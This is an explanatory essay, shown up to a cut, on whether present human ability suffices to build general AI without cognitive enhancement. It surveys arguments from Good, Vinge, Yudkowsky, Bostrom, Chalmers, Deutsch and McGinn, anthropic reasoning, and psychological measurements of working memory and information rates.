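# Whether Humans Are Intelligent Enough to Build General AI Without First Enhancing Themselves

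## What the claim says and where it came from

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is machine intelligence that matches people across nearly all cognitive tasks. Some definitions set a much higher standard than others, but they share the idea of a single system with that breadth. Soon after the first electronic computers appeared, mathematicians began to ask whether people could build such a system, and at least one wondered whether people might have to become more intelligent first.

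The sufficiency claim is that present human ability, pooled across many people and aided by ordinary tools, is enough to build general machine intelligence. Human enhancement means raising people's own cognitive ability with drugs, genetics, brain implants or similar methods. If the claim is true, enhancement might speed the work but would not be necessary. Someone who rejects the claim thinks unenhanced humans would fall short, however long they tried.

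### A threshold and a rate

Suppose a man has to empty a flat into a van. If he cannot lift the wardrobe, giving him a week instead of an afternoon does not help. If he can lift everything, a stronger man might still finish sooner. He is strong enough for the job if he can lift the wardrobe, but how much extra strength would help depends on when the van leaves.

Let $a$ be the ability someone brings to a task and $T(a)$ the time the task takes. The threshold $a^*$ is the ability below which $T(a)$ is infinite. The sufficiency claim is that humanity's present $a$ is at or above $a^*$ for building AGI. The claim that enhancement would help is that $T(a)$ falls as $a$ rises. Both can be true, and most people who accept the first seem to accept the second. So from evidence about speed (say, that abler scientists make more discoveries), we can learn about the slope of $T$ but rather little about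 where $a^*$ lies.

This is a simplification, since ability is not a single number. Also, a $T$ of five hundred years would satisfy the sufficiency claim as stated, but hardly anyone who argues about AGI would be content with that. People usually have a deadline in mind, perhaps a few decades, and adding one makes the claim stronger and easier to refute.

IQ scores are a poor way to mark the threshold. Test makers scale IQ to a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15 points, so a score of 130 puts a person ahead of roughly 98 people in 100. That is a rank. It does not mean 30 percent more of anything, and nobody has shown that building AGI "takes" an IQ of 160. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2006), in the draft of a chapter on AI and global risk, compared the differences that such tests pick up to millimetre differences in height among a species of giants. On his scale, the whole range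 from the village idiot to Einstein is a small dot on the range from amoeba to human. If that is the right scale, the threshold for AGI could easily lie below everyone alive or above everyone alive, and it would be something of a coincidence for it to fall inside the dot. (I would not lean on this too hard, as the saying goes: the problems that scientists work on are mostly ones near the edge of what people can do, so coincidences of this kind are less surprising than they look.)

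The claim also does not require anyone to understand intelligence. Natural selection produced human minds without any understanding, by keeping chance mutations that worked. Yudkowsky warned that AI might come about in a similar way, with researchers accumulating working algorithms without deeply understanding the combined system. Modern systems fit this description fairly well. Engineers choose the data and write the training procedure, which automatically adjusts a neural network's numerical parameters to reduce its errors on that data, but they do not write the resulting abilities. Building AGI may therefore require people to be able to set up a successful search for intelligence, which could take much less ability than explaining it.

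Whether humans can build AGI safely is a separate question. Alignment, the work of making an AI system reliably pursue what its makers intend, could demand more ability than building the system does. A person can consistently think that humans are clever enough to build AGI but not to align it, and so regard the truth of the sufficiency claim as bad news.

### Whose ability, and with what help

Humans can build airliners, even though no single person could design one from the alloys up. The ability that matters is what many people can do together through writing, specialisation, institutions and tools.

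Pooling like that doesn't work for every task, though. Ten people who each cannot follow a proof may be no better at following it together. If building AGI requires an insight that one person must grasp whole, then success depends on the limits of the best individual minds, and adding researchers only raises the chance that one of them is capable of it. If the work breaks into pieces that ordinary specialists can handle, individual limits matter much less. Much of the disagreement over the sufficiency claim is about which of these descriptions is closer to the truth.

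AI assistance, in which existing AI systems do part of the work of AI research, is different from human enhancement. The philosophers Erler and Müller define human enhancement as technology that improves a person's functioning beyond what is considered normal, or gives that person capabilities that "normal" people lack. They use another term, intellectual augmentation, when discussing what AI can do for human thinking. An engineer who takes a stimulant has changed something about herself, but one who has a language model write her test code is as able without the model as she was before.

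The phrase "ordinary tools" does not clearly cover AI assistance. It surely covers a compiler, which translates a programmer's code into machine instructions. But if AI systems did most of the research behind the first AGI, a defender of the sufficiency claim could point out that people had built those systems, and a sceptic could reply that people had not completed the final stage by themselves. Both would have a point. Such a case would still count against the view that enhancement has to come first, because nobody's brain would have changed.

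### How the question arose

The British statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing during the war, considered both routes early on. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) described how people might build a thinking machine. He wrote that programming techniques alone might not be enough, and that the builders might need brain-like networks with partly random connections, taught like a baby through demonstration and positive and negative reinforcement. He thought the main problem was perhaps to reach the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with a baby's latent intelligence would then cost many times more, but one with the latent intelligence of a baby Newton would add only a small percentage to that cost. The builders could educate this machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and more economical one.

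Under this plan, the human designers only have to build a machine about as gifted as the best of them. Good gave no calculation to show that the last step would be cheap. He raised one obstacle in a note, that brains above a certain size might face insurmountable problems of organisation, but he found other explanations for the limits of human intelligence more acceptable.

He also allowed that the plan might fail because machines might turn out to have a ceiling, useful for retrieving information and translating but uninspired by the standards of gifted people. In that case, he wrote, the main hope of an explosive development in science and the arts would lie with "specially bred men and women". He thought it "odds on" that no such ceiling existed. He added that the ceiling might hold until artificially bred geniuses attacked the problem, which comes very close to denying the sufficiency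 claim. Good had therefore considered that humans might need to be enhanced first, but thought it would probably be unnecessary. He guessed that the whole development would happen in 1978.

Three years later, the opening argument no longer included the detour. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) wrote that designing such a machine would require people to understand more about the human brain, or human thought, or both. He did not say that it would also require better brains. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. People would therefore need to build only the first one. Good assumed that they could, and the philosopher David Chalmers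 later tried to supply an argument for that assumption. Good's forecast that this would more probably than not happen within the twentieth century was wrong, but the missed date is evidence about $T$ and does not change $a^*$.

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge thought that enhancing human intelligence was very likely "a much easier road" to superhuman intelligence than building pure AI. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he listed four ways in which technology might produce greater-than-human intelligence: computers that "wake up", large networks that do so together with their users, interfaces so intimate that their users count as superhuman, and biological improvement of the human intellect. He called the human-centred approach intelligence amplification, and thought it easier because the hardest development problems have already been solved in humans. Building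 on what exists ought to be easier than first working out what people are and then building machines that reproduce all of it.

Vinge was comparing routes to superhuman intelligence, which goes beyond AGI, and he said outright that he was not proposing less AI research or less money for it. His argument is therefore not a case for enhancing people before anyone tries to build AGI. Most of his amplification projects also concerned tools and collective ability rather than enhancement in the sense used here. He wanted human and computer teams at chess tournaments, better software for group work, and the internet used as a combined human and machine tool. He remarked that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get top marks on any written intelligence test in existence. Only the more speculative projects, such as links between brains and computers, involved the body directly.

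Vinge did describe one future in which human ability is the limit. If single neurons compute far more than most researchers believed, he wrote, the hardware of 1992 might fall short of the brain by as much as ten orders of magnitude. Hardware progress might then level off in the early 2000s, because people could not automate the increasingly complex work of designing it. The result would be very powerful machines that never wake up, and designers would have reached their limit on hardware before they had properly tried to build a mind.

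The most direct comparison of building AI with enhancing humans came from Yudkowsky (2008), in *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk*. A blog reposted the relevant part of the chapter as *AI versus human intelligence enhancement* (2009). Yudkowsky assumed that minds smarter than any human will eventually exist, and asked whether people might prefer to get there by augmenting themselves. He considered a deliberately extreme case in which engineers scan people into computers and upgrade them step by step before anyone develops AI. He likened this to enlarging a living bird to the size of a jumbo jet through small modifications, while keeping it alive and flying. He argued that building the jet from scratch is hard but still easier than enlarging the bird, and that anyone who knew enough about minds to upgrade one safely would probably have known enough to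 build an AI some time before.

Yudkowsky also argued against milder enhancement. A drug that makes an average person as clever as the cleverest people already alive adds no ability the world lacked, and the effort might be better spent finding a very clever person and setting them to work. This seems right about whether anyone is clever enough to build general AI, but it neglects how fast the work would go. Many more very able researchers could speed it up a lot, even if none of them surpassed the best people today. The bird analogy counts against redesigning a working brain, but much less against selecting embryos by their genes, which uses existing variation and requires no theory of how brains think. Yudkowsky did not claim to be very confident that AI was the easier or safer route.

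In the second chapter of *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, compared five routes to superintelligence: AI, whole brain emulation (scanning a brain in detail and running it as software), biological enhancement, brain–computer interfaces, and networks and organisations. According to *SRG 4*, an online reading group's summary with page references, he expected emulation and biological enhancement to succeed after enough incremental progress in existing technologies. He found the path to AI less clear and possibly discontinuous. He concluded that the existence of many paths makes it more likely that one of them will succeed, though the comparison could also be read as favouring enhancement.

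Bostrom did not treat enhancement as a precondition for AI. He thought enhanced people could build it sooner, and he expected machines to eventually become much more intelligent than biological brains can. He was less optimistic about implants, because a healthy person can get most of the same benefits by using their eyes and hands to operate a computer outside the body.

More recently, the argument for enhancement has shifted from building AGI to surviving it. In *HIA and X-risk part 1*, tsvibt (2025) reports that Yudkowsky now suggests human intelligence amplification as a main way, perhaps the main way, to avoid extinction by AGI, provided the world has delayed AGI for a while. The hope is that much smarter people would solve alignment. The emphasis has changed since the 2008 chapter, but the proposal still relies on the sufficiency claim, because there would be little point in delaying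 AGI if unenhanced people couldn't build it.

Shulman (2023), in *Comment on ‘We have to upgrade’*, agreed that enhancement could help with alignment if it were available at scale before AGI, but doubted that people would get very much out of it by then. He also did not think it would let people keep pace with AGI for more than a few weeks or months, because research would keep improving the machines while human brains stayed much the same. He thought its value would have to come mainly from better early decisions, such as aligning the first AGI successfully.

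## Arguments from theory about the ability required

In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) set out the argument that Good had skipped. He used "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. His first premise was that there will be AI within centuries unless a defeater prevents it.

A defeater, in his sense, stops intelligent systems from using their existing capacity to create other intelligent systems. A nuclear war or a general decision not to go ahead would count, but a lack of ability would not. If people are not clever enough to build AI, the premise is false, so his arguments for it have to show that people have the capacity.

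### Copying a brain

The argument he came to rely on most concerns brain emulation:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. People will have the capacity to emulate this machine before long.
3. If they emulate it, there will be AI.

Emulating a brain, in this sense, means simulating its internal processes closely enough to approximately reproduce its behaviour. The argument suits the sufficiency claim because copying takes less understanding than designing. The builders need a good model of neurons and synapses, a detailed scan of how one brain connects them, and a fast enough computer, but they don't need to know how these produce thought. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, a 2012 response to 26 commentaries, Chalmers used this point against the AI researcher Igor Aleksander, who had claimed that designing a greater-than-human intelligence requires complete self-knowledge. Chalmers answered that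 people could copy a brain by brute force first and develop the theory later, by experimenting on the emulation. Emulation therefore doesn't depend on whether a mind can fully understand itself.

Most of the famous philosophical objections to AI have little to do with the ability of its builders. The physicist Roger Penrose denies that a computer could emulate the brain, because he holds that the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm captures. Chalmers replied that people could then build a system that uses the same processes. The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block doubt that a brain emulation would have a mind even if it behaved like a person. Chalmers set that doubt aside by measuring intelligence through behaviour alone. If either objection were correct, it would apply equally to builders with enhanced intelligence.

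The second premise also raises the question of human ability. Chalmers supported it partly by arguing that a computer can simulate physical processes as closely as anyone likes, and partly by pointing to the steady progress of biology, in which he saw no sign of a limit. The first argument shows only that an emulation could exist. In practice, the less the builders understand about brains, the more computing they need. Simulating a brain atom by atom takes little insight into brains but an enormous amount of computing. Simulating it neuron by neuron takes far less computing, but somebody must first establish that the details below that level don't matter. A commenter in the LessWrong thread *What if Strong AI is just not possible?* imagined the worst case, a brain so sensitive to microscopic details that simplified simulations aren't intelligent and faithful ones run too slowly to be useful.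 Real brains keep working through fevers and a few drinks, so they are probably not that sensitive.

In his reply, Chalmers estimated roughly how long the project would take. He expected people to simulate individual cells and their connections very well by the end of this century. He allowed a second century for any remaining structure that matters, and a third for bodies and surroundings. He admitted that these estimates were not scientific. They add up to a $T$ of nearly three hundred years.

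### Matching a mind and exceeding it

Chalmers also considered structural reasons why an intelligence explosion might fail. One such reason, which he called "failure of takeoff," would be that more intelligent systems are possible but human intelligence is too low to create them.

His own notation makes this fairly exact. Let $G(x)$ be the level of some capacity in a system $x$, such as programming skill, and let $G'(x)$ be the highest level of that capacity that $x$ is able to create in another system. Takeoff requires

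$$G'(\text{humans}) > G(\text{humans}).$$

The sufficiency claim is slightly weaker. If AGI is a machine that matches people, the claim requires only $G'(\text{humans}) \geq G(\text{humans})$ for the capacities that matter. People could therefore build AGI without causing a takeoff, if they can build machines as capable as themselves but no more capable.

Humans might be able to build human-level AI by emulating brains but be unable to go further, because improving an emulation only makes it a more accurate copy. Chalmers granted that emulation alone would not clearly lead to AI+, meaning AI more intelligent than humans. He expected it to help people find a method that did, for instance by running emulated researchers on fast hardware or by letting scientists experiment on simulated brains. He also thought it implausible from the outset that human limits lie at exactly the point of creating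 human-level intelligence. That seems right, but it depends on a judgement about how strange such a coincidence would be, which is hard to make reliably.

He answered failure of takeoff in only a few lines, arguing that his earlier arguments for AI and AI+ suggest humans are at a takeoff point for capacities such as programming, since people can apparently emulate physical systems like brains and then improve on them. This gives no new reason to accept the second premise of the emulation argument to someone who doubts it. He did say that he had no knockdown argument against any of the obstacles, and he considered diminishing returns a more serious structural obstacle.

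The LessWrong thread contains a more specific account of how takeoff could fail. It argues that building human-level AI takes sufficiently advanced tools, and that making those tools takes a level of understanding that the "hardware limitations" of the human brain rule out. Computers don't have these limitations, but people would already need that understanding to program them. The weak step is the claim that people must understand the tools before they can make them. People often learn how something works by tinkering with a version they only half understand, and Newcomen's engines were pumping water out of mines about a century before Carnot worked out the theory of heat engines. Another commenter asked what would stop people from simulating a million brains and linking them together, and someone else asked why this should work so much better than email. The second question is a good one,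 because if the missing idea is too complex for any one brain to understand, a million linked brains may not understand it either.

Chalmers mentioned machine learning as another route, in which people create an initial system and a learning algorithm, then expose the system to the right environment. He didn't give separate premises for this route, but they are easy to reconstruct. First, people can write a learning system that starts out much less capable than they are. Second, with enough experience, some such system reaches human level. So people need to be able to write the learner and choose its environment. The argument depends on the second premise, and theory gives little reason to accept or reject it. In 2010 he thought software was the main bottleneck and that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. The learning systems people have built since then are empirical rather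 than theoretical evidence.

### Evolution and the luck of observers

Natural selection made human intelligence with no foresight at all, which makes it tempting to think that people, who do have foresight, should be able to do it faster. In the version of Chalmers, with the qualification he added to meet objections, the argument has two premises:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence mechanically and without miracles.
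2. If evolution did so, then people can produce AI before long.

*How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) splits the second premise into two inferences. The first is that because evolution produced intelligence, doing so was not very hard for evolution. The second is that if producing intelligence was not very hard for evolution, it will not be extremely hard for engineers.

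They pointed out that the second step needs some optimism about engineers, which the evidence from evolution cannot justify. Enough optimism would make the evolutionary argument unnecessary, since engineers could then solve even problems that are extremely hard for blind search. This gap is serious when human ability is in question. Evolution had hundreds of millions of years and a planet full of animals in which to try out changes to nervous systems. Foresight beats that only where engineers can tell in advance which changes are likely to help, and the argument was supposed to establish whether people can do this for intelligence.

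The paper is better known for its objection to the first step. Even if workable designs for intelligence were so rare that only one life-bearing planet in $10^{1000}$ ever produced it, every civilisation that arose would find that evolution had succeeded on its own planet. It would find the same if intelligence arose nearly everywhere, so on the face of it the observation supports neither hypothesis.

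That way of reasoning is disputed in anthropics, the study of how to reason from the fact that one exists as an observer. Shulman and Bostrom compared two principles. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), you reason as if you were a random draw from some class of observers. The Self-Indication Assumption (SIA) adds that, since you exist, you should favour hypotheses on which more observers exist. In their example, God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people in numbered rooms if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails. You find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. Everyone is in those rooms if the coin landed heads, but only one person in a hundred is if it landed tails, so the probability of heads under SSA is 100/101. Under SIA, tails first becomes a hundred times likelier because it creates a hundred times as many people. The two factors cancel, so heads and tails are equally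 likely.

If the class of observers is evolved intelligent beings, SSA does not change the odds between the hard and easy hypotheses. SIA multiplies the odds for the easy one by something like $10^{1000}$, so even evidence favouring the hard one by a trillion trillion to one would make no practical difference. Chalmers said he was fairly sympathetic to SIA. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledged that people may object to drawing such a strong conclusion from almost no evidence. They also noted that anyone who accepts SIA and gives any positive probability to a universe with infinitely many observers like them must be certain that they live in one.

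Someone who prefers SSA needs evidence that the existence of observers does not guarantee. One source is convergent evolution, in which separate lineages evolve similar abilities. Intelligent observers must have intelligent ancestors, but they could exist without intelligence evolving in other lineages. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system, yet octopuses also evolved memory, visual communication and tool use. Crows, whose lineage split from the human one about 300 million years ago, evolved similar abilities. One crow, Betty, bent a straight wire into a hook to fetch a bucket of food without any training. The evolution of fairly clever animals from ones with simple nervous systems was therefore probably not a fluke.

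There is less evidence about the steps before and after that stretch. Nervous systems evolved only once, so all these animals could share the benefit of one extraordinary accident in a common ancestor. No second species has reached human-level intelligence, although the first to reach it may have taken the niche. An octopus brain may also work on principles that don't scale up, much as a chess program can beat everyone at chess without being a step towards more general intelligence. Slides by Shulman, hosted by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), leave the same alternatives open: human-level intelligence evolves fairly easily, or the last step from crow or chimp to human is hard, or the ancestral brain was unusually easy to extend and observers find themselves descended from it for that reason.

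Timing provides some evidence about the last step. The physicist Brandon Carter and the economist Robin Hanson studied cases in which several very improbable steps must happen in sequence before a planet becomes uninhabitable. The chance of completing $n$ such steps within a time $t$ grows as $t^n$, so on the rare planets where they all happen, they tend to finish late. People appeared about four-fifths of the way through Earth's habitable period. If there had been seven hard steps, only about $0.8^7$, or 21 percent, of the successful planets would have completed them that early, and with many more steps Earth would be very unusual. Shulman and Bostrom inferred with high confidence that at most one hard step has happened in the 6 million years since humans and chimpanzees split. This is somewhat encouraging, but even one hard step could be very difficult for engineers if they have to repeat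 it.

They also estimated how much computing power it would take to rerun evolution on computers instead of relying on insight. They counted $10^{19}$ insects with about $10^5$ neurons each, for a total of $10^{24}$ neurons, and added a factor of ten for all other animals. They estimated that simulating $10^{25}$ neurons through a billion years of evolution in one year would take between $10^{31}$ and $10^{44}$ floating-point operations per second (FLOPS), depending on how detailed the simulated neurons are. The low end seems to be a mistake, since their inputs give $10^{34}$ FLOPS even at one operation per second for each neuron. The supercomputer they cited as the most powerful in the world ran at $10^{16}$ FLOPS. Computers had recently been taking about 6.7 years to become ten times as powerful, so another century at that pace would add about 15 orders of magnitude and reach only $10^{31}$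 FLOPS.

Engineers wouldn't have to repeat all of evolution. They could select directly for intelligence instead of for surviving parasites, and skip mutations that have always been lethal. Shulman and Bostrom thought the savings could be "5 or 10 or 25 orders of magnitude" and saw no good basis for choosing between these figures. Each of these savings comes from knowledge of the problem that people have and evolution lacked, so the amount of computing required depends on human insight.

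Because of worries about complexity and selection effects, Chalmers gave the evolutionary argument a secondary role and relied mainly on emulation. This ranking seems reasonable. Human brains show that general intelligence is physically possible and that ordinary matter can run it on about twenty watts, but they are weaker evidence of how hard such a system is to find.

### Von Neumann's threshold of complexity

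According to an old intuition, a maker must be more complex than what it makes. A machine tool is more complicated than the parts it produces, and a machine that builds another machine seems to need both the full plan of its product and the equipment to carry out that plan. If this were always true, AGI built by humans would have to be a little simpler than humans, and any AGI it built would have to be simpler still.

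The mathematician John von Neumann addressed this problem in lectures in the late 1940s, which Arthur Burks edited after von Neumann's death as *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966). Living things break the supposed law, since they reproduce without loss of complexity and their descendants have sometimes become more complicated. Von Neumann concluded that there is a critical level of complexity, below which automata can make only simpler automata and above which they can make others at least as complex as themselves. He admitted that he had only a vague idea of what complexity was, but he showed how an automaton above that level could work.

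His design has three working parts. Part $A$ builds any machine whose description it receives. Part $B$ copies descriptions. Part $C$ runs the other two in the right order and puts the copied description inside the new machine. Write $\phi(X)$ for the description of a machine $X$. If the automaton $A+B+C$ carries $\phi(A+B+C)$, it builds a duplicate of itself, description included. Now give it a longer description instead, of itself plus some extra machinery $D$:

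$$(A+B+C)+\phi(A+B+C+D)\;\longrightarrow\;(A+B+C+D)+\phi(A+B+C+D).$$

The offspring has a part that its parent lacked, and it can pass that part on.

This refutes the old intuition in principle, and some people have taken it to suggest that humans are safely above von Neumann's threshold. They are, but the threshold is far too low to show whether people can build AGI. Bacteria are above it too, since they copy themselves and some of their descendants are very complicated. In von Neumann's scheme, the longer description $\phi(A+B+C+D)$ has to come from either a designer or random changes that happen to work. People would have little trouble manufacturing an AGI from complete instructions, but they don't have those instructions, and $a^*$ is the ability required to find them.

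### Universal explainers and closed problems

The physicist David Deutsch thinks there is a threshold for finding things out as well, and that people have crossed it. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he called people universal explainers. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. Any general-purpose computer can carry out any computation that another can, given enough time and memory, and it can simulate any physical system, including a brain.
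2. People can come to explain anything that has an explanation, using writing and machines where their own memory or speed falls short.
3. A mind could therefore be faster than a human one or have more memory, but it could not understand anything that would remain forever closed to people.

If this is right, humans are intelligent enough to build general AI without enhancing themselves, because intelligence has an explanation and people can therefore find it. Enhancement might reduce $T$, but it could never let people solve a new class of problems.

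The first premise is widely accepted, but it doesn't imply the second. A patient clerk with enough paper could carry out any computer program by hand, including one that proves theorems he can't follow. That makes him universal in Turing's sense, but it gives no reason to think he would understand what the program was doing, let alone that he could have written it. Deutsch also argued that believing in a realm closed to human explanation is no better than believing in the supernatural. This is a good reason to be wary of anyone who declares a problem insoluble. But a species can be unable to think of certain ideas, as dogs are, without anything supernatural being involved.

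The argument also depends heavily on the qualifier "given enough time." Humans could be universal explainers and still need ten thousand years to explain intelligence.

In his essay *Creative Blocks* (2012), David Deutsch wrote that AGI research had made no progress towards general intelligence in its whole history because it lacked a philosophical theory of how minds create new explanations. He thought more work on existing methods would not produce AGI without such a theory.

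Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who has spent much of his career on AGI, replied to Deutsch in *The Real Reasons We Don't Have AGI Yet* (2012). He agreed that AGI was possible but blamed its absence on weak hardware, very small budgets for AGI work, and the difficulty of getting many different algorithms to work together in one system, rather than on the lack of a philosophical breakthrough. He and Deutsch therefore agreed about the sufficiency claim but disagreed about the kind of ability that would make it true. In Deutsch's view, progress depends on a single person having one deep idea, while in Goertzel's it depends on a very large engineering effort that many people can share.

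The philosopher Colin McGinn defended something close to the opposite of Deutsch's premise. In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), he called a mind cognitively closed to a property if its ways of forming concepts can never let it grasp that property. Monkeys, for example, presumably can't grasp what an electron is. Human minds are products of biology too, so it would be surprising if nothing were closed to them. McGinn argued that they are closed to whatever property of the brain produces consciousness. Introspection reveals consciousness but not the brain, and perception reveals the brain but not consciousness. He thought neither could ever provide the concept that links them.

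Even if McGinn was right, little follows for AGI. His argument relies on consciousness being invisible from the outside, whereas anyone can observe and test intelligence, at least in the behavioural sense that Chalmers used. Builders may also not need the concept if they copy a brain or train a learning system. Closure would matter more if AGI required a full theory of intelligence and people were closed to that theory, but McGinn gave no argument that they are.

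The general premise that some things are probably beyond people is still hard to dismiss. Daniel Dennett objected to the comparison with monkeys because a monkey can't even ask about electrons, whereas people can at least state the problems that are supposed to be beyond them. Understanding a question is evidence that people can find the answer, but it doesn't guarantee that they can. People also can't tell whether an unsolved problem is beyond them or just hasn't been solved yet.

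### The stupidest species that could do it

In *Superintelligence* (excerpted on organism.earth), Bostrom suggested that humans are probably "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization", rather than the smartest, and that they filled this niche because they got there first. The idea is that brains improved slowly and civilisation began more or less as soon as some species was capable of it, so that species was only just capable.

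People use this remark to argue both sides. A sceptic can say that a species barely clever enough to develop farming and cities should not expect to solve the hardest engineering problem there is. An optimist can answer that the same species went on to develop quantum mechanics and land on the moon, so minimally intelligent minds can evidently achieve a great deal once they can store what they learn.

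Neither conclusion follows from the remark alone. Let $c^*$ be the least ability with which a species can start a technological civilisation. Bostrom claims that human ability, at least at the start, was only slightly above $c^*$. The sufficiency claim depends on how far human ability is from $a^*$, the threshold for building AGI, which Bostrom doesn't mention. If $a^*$ is much higher than $c^*$, people fall short. If starting a civilisation is the hard part and everything afterwards is accumulation, $a^*$ could be about the same as $c^*$, or even lower. The remark also concerns individual brains at the dawn of civilisation, and people can now do far more together even though their brains haven't changed much.

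The reasoning behind the remark may also be weak. The blog post *How minimal is our intelligence?* asked how much the timing of civilisation depended on the species' IQ and how much on other factors. There is a decent case for other factors. People with brains much like modern ones lived for well over a hundred thousand years without farming. Then, within several thousand years of the end of the last ice age, long-separated populations in the Middle East, China and the Americas took it up independently. A warmer and steadier climate explains this much better than a lucky mutation in each population. If so, humans may have been well above $c^*$ long before they began farming, and held back by the climate. This does not undermine Bostrom's other point, that much smarter biological species are possible.

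### How lucky people would have to be

The last argument is that it would be a coincidence if human intelligence were just high enough. In a LessWrong exchange about how to make AI safe, one participant asked why anyone should expect this. There are presumably a great many levels of intelligence above the human one, and people weren't designed for this job. If the difficulty of the problem could fall anywhere, it would take some luck for it to fall within human reach. The other participant replied that people have already invented so many astounding things that a shortage of time and attention is probably the only obstacle to inventing most things that can exist. The same reasoning applies to building AI at all.

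It helps to put numbers on this. Suppose difficulty runs from 0 to 100, pooled human ability sits at 20, and every level of difficulty is equally likely. The chance that people are able enough is then 20 percent. Now suppose some evidence comes in that is ten times as likely if people are able enough as it is if they are not. Perhaps they have a run of partial successes that would be surprising if the whole thing were beyond them. The odds start at 20 to 80, or 0.25, and the evidence multiplies them by ten:

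$$0.25 \times 10 = 2.5, \qquad \frac{2.5}{1+2.5} \approx 0.71.$$

So the chance goes from 20 percent to about 71 percent.

But nobody knows what the units on this scale are. Suppose instead that difficulty runs from 1 to 100 and that every doubling is equally likely to contain the answer, so the probability is spread evenly over the logarithm of difficulty. People are still at 20, but the starting chance is $\log 20 / \log 100$, or about 65 percent, and the same evidence raises it to about 95 percent. Spreading the probability evenly over the square of difficulty would instead make both chances lower than they were on the original scale.

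| Assumption about difficulty | Chance before the evidence | Chance after it |
|---|---|---|
| Even over the squares from 0 to 10,000 | 4% | 29% |
| Even from 0 to 100 | 20% | 71% |
| Even over the logarithms from 1 to 100 | 65% | 95% |

People are at the same point in every row, so the starting figure in the argument from luck depends almost entirely on the choice of scale, and difficulty has no natural scale. The participant who raised the argument conceded that a lot depends on the framing. Chalmers had noticed the same problem with his own case for an intelligence explosion, which almost certainly fails on some rescaled version, perhaps a logarithmic one, of any measure of intelligence on which it succeeds.

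The participant also made the coincidence look worse by arguing that experience rules out the cases in which human ability far exceeds what the problem needs, because people would have solved it already. On the first scale, suppose this removes every difficulty below 15. Success then covers only the 5 points from 15 to 20, while failure covers 80, so the chance of success starts at about 6 percent and the evidence raises it to only 38 percent.

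But that extra step conflates the ability required to build AGI with the time it takes. Medieval cathedral builders lacked the wire and the physics to make a radio, and people with the same sort of brains made radios once they had both. AGI could likewise be well within human ability and still have had to wait for fast computers. Its absence in the twentieth century rules out some of the possibilities in which it is easy to build, but far from all of them.

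The factor of ten applies to any starting probability. Someone who starts at 4 percent and someone who starts at 65 percent should both multiply their odds by ten, so they can agree on how strong a piece of evidence is even if they never agree on a starting probability.

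## Measured limits of human cognition and ways around them

Ability has no natural scale, which weakens the argument from luck, but psychologists can measure a few mental limits in ordinary units. People can keep about four things in mind at once, and their behaviour carries about ten bits of information per second. These numbers are surprisingly low, but they also describe the people who built airliners and sent a probe past Pluto, so they can't by themselves show that AGI is out of reach. Whether the limits prevent people from building AGI depends on which kinds of work they affect and whether people can get around them.

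### About four items at a time

Working memory holds the small amount of information that a person is actively using. In 1956 the psychologist George Miller suggested that it holds about seven chunks, where a chunk is a group of items that someone remembers as one unit. The letters BBC are one chunk to most British people but three to someone who has never heard of the broadcaster. Cowan (2001) argued in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* that the true limit is three to five chunks, averaging about four. Cowan thought that people reach seven by silently rehearsing the list or by combining items into bigger chunks without the experimenter noticing.

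He therefore collected experiments that make both tricks difficult. In one kind, a recording reads out digits quickly and stops without warning, and the listener has to repeat the most recent ones. In another, a screen flashes $N$ coloured squares, goes blank for about a second, then shows one square again, and the viewer says whether its colour has changed. If she remembers $k$ of the squares, she knows the answer with probability $k/N$. Otherwise she guesses "changed" with some probability $g$. Her rate of correctly reported changes, $H$, and her rate of false alarms, $F$, are then

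$$H = \frac{k}{N} + \left(1-\frac{k}{N}\right)g, \qquad F = \left(1-\frac{k}{N}\right)g,$$

and subtracting one from the other gives $k = N(H-F)$. Someone who sees eight squares, catches 70 percent of the changes and gives false alarms 20 percent of the time remembers $8 \times 0.5 = 4$ of them.

Other psychologists have disputed whether this is a single limit. A commentary published with the article, *The magical number 4 in vision* (2001), argued that the limits on visual processing are separate from those on other kinds of memory. Another, *The magic number four* (2001), cited an experiment in which people memorise a short list and then say whether a test item was on it. They take longer to answer with each extra item on the list. It is unclear why checking four items should take longer than checking two if all four are in attention together.

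Chunks are also hard to count. *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* describes experiments in which Chen and Cowan taught people pairs of words until each pair worked as a unit. When people had to recall words in exact order, they did about as well with eight single words as with four learned pairs, which suggests a limit on words rather than chunks. When the experimenters blocked silent rehearsal, people recalled about three chunks whatever the length of the list. According to *Chunking and Redintegration in Verbal Short-Term Memory*, recall tends to get worse as items are added, even if the number of chunks stays the same. In its best-fitting model, some chunks fall apart and others move into long-term memory. *Modelling Working Memory Capacity* shows that researchers still debate how to define and measure the limit.

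Whether working memory holds three chunks or seven makes little difference to building AGI, because practice can make the chunks much larger. In a 1980 experiment, Ericsson, Chase and Faloon trained a student for about 230 hours to repeat strings of random digits. He was a keen runner who learned to encode groups of digits as race times, and his span rose from 7 digits to 79. It dropped back to about six when they switched to letters, so his working memory had apparently not grown.

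### About ten bits per second

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, used existing studies and competition records to estimate how many bits per second a person can turn into behaviour. An expert typist manages 120 words a minute, or 2 per second. With five characters to a word, and about one bit per character because English is so predictable, that makes

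$$2 \times 5 \times 1 = 10 \text{ bits per second}.$$

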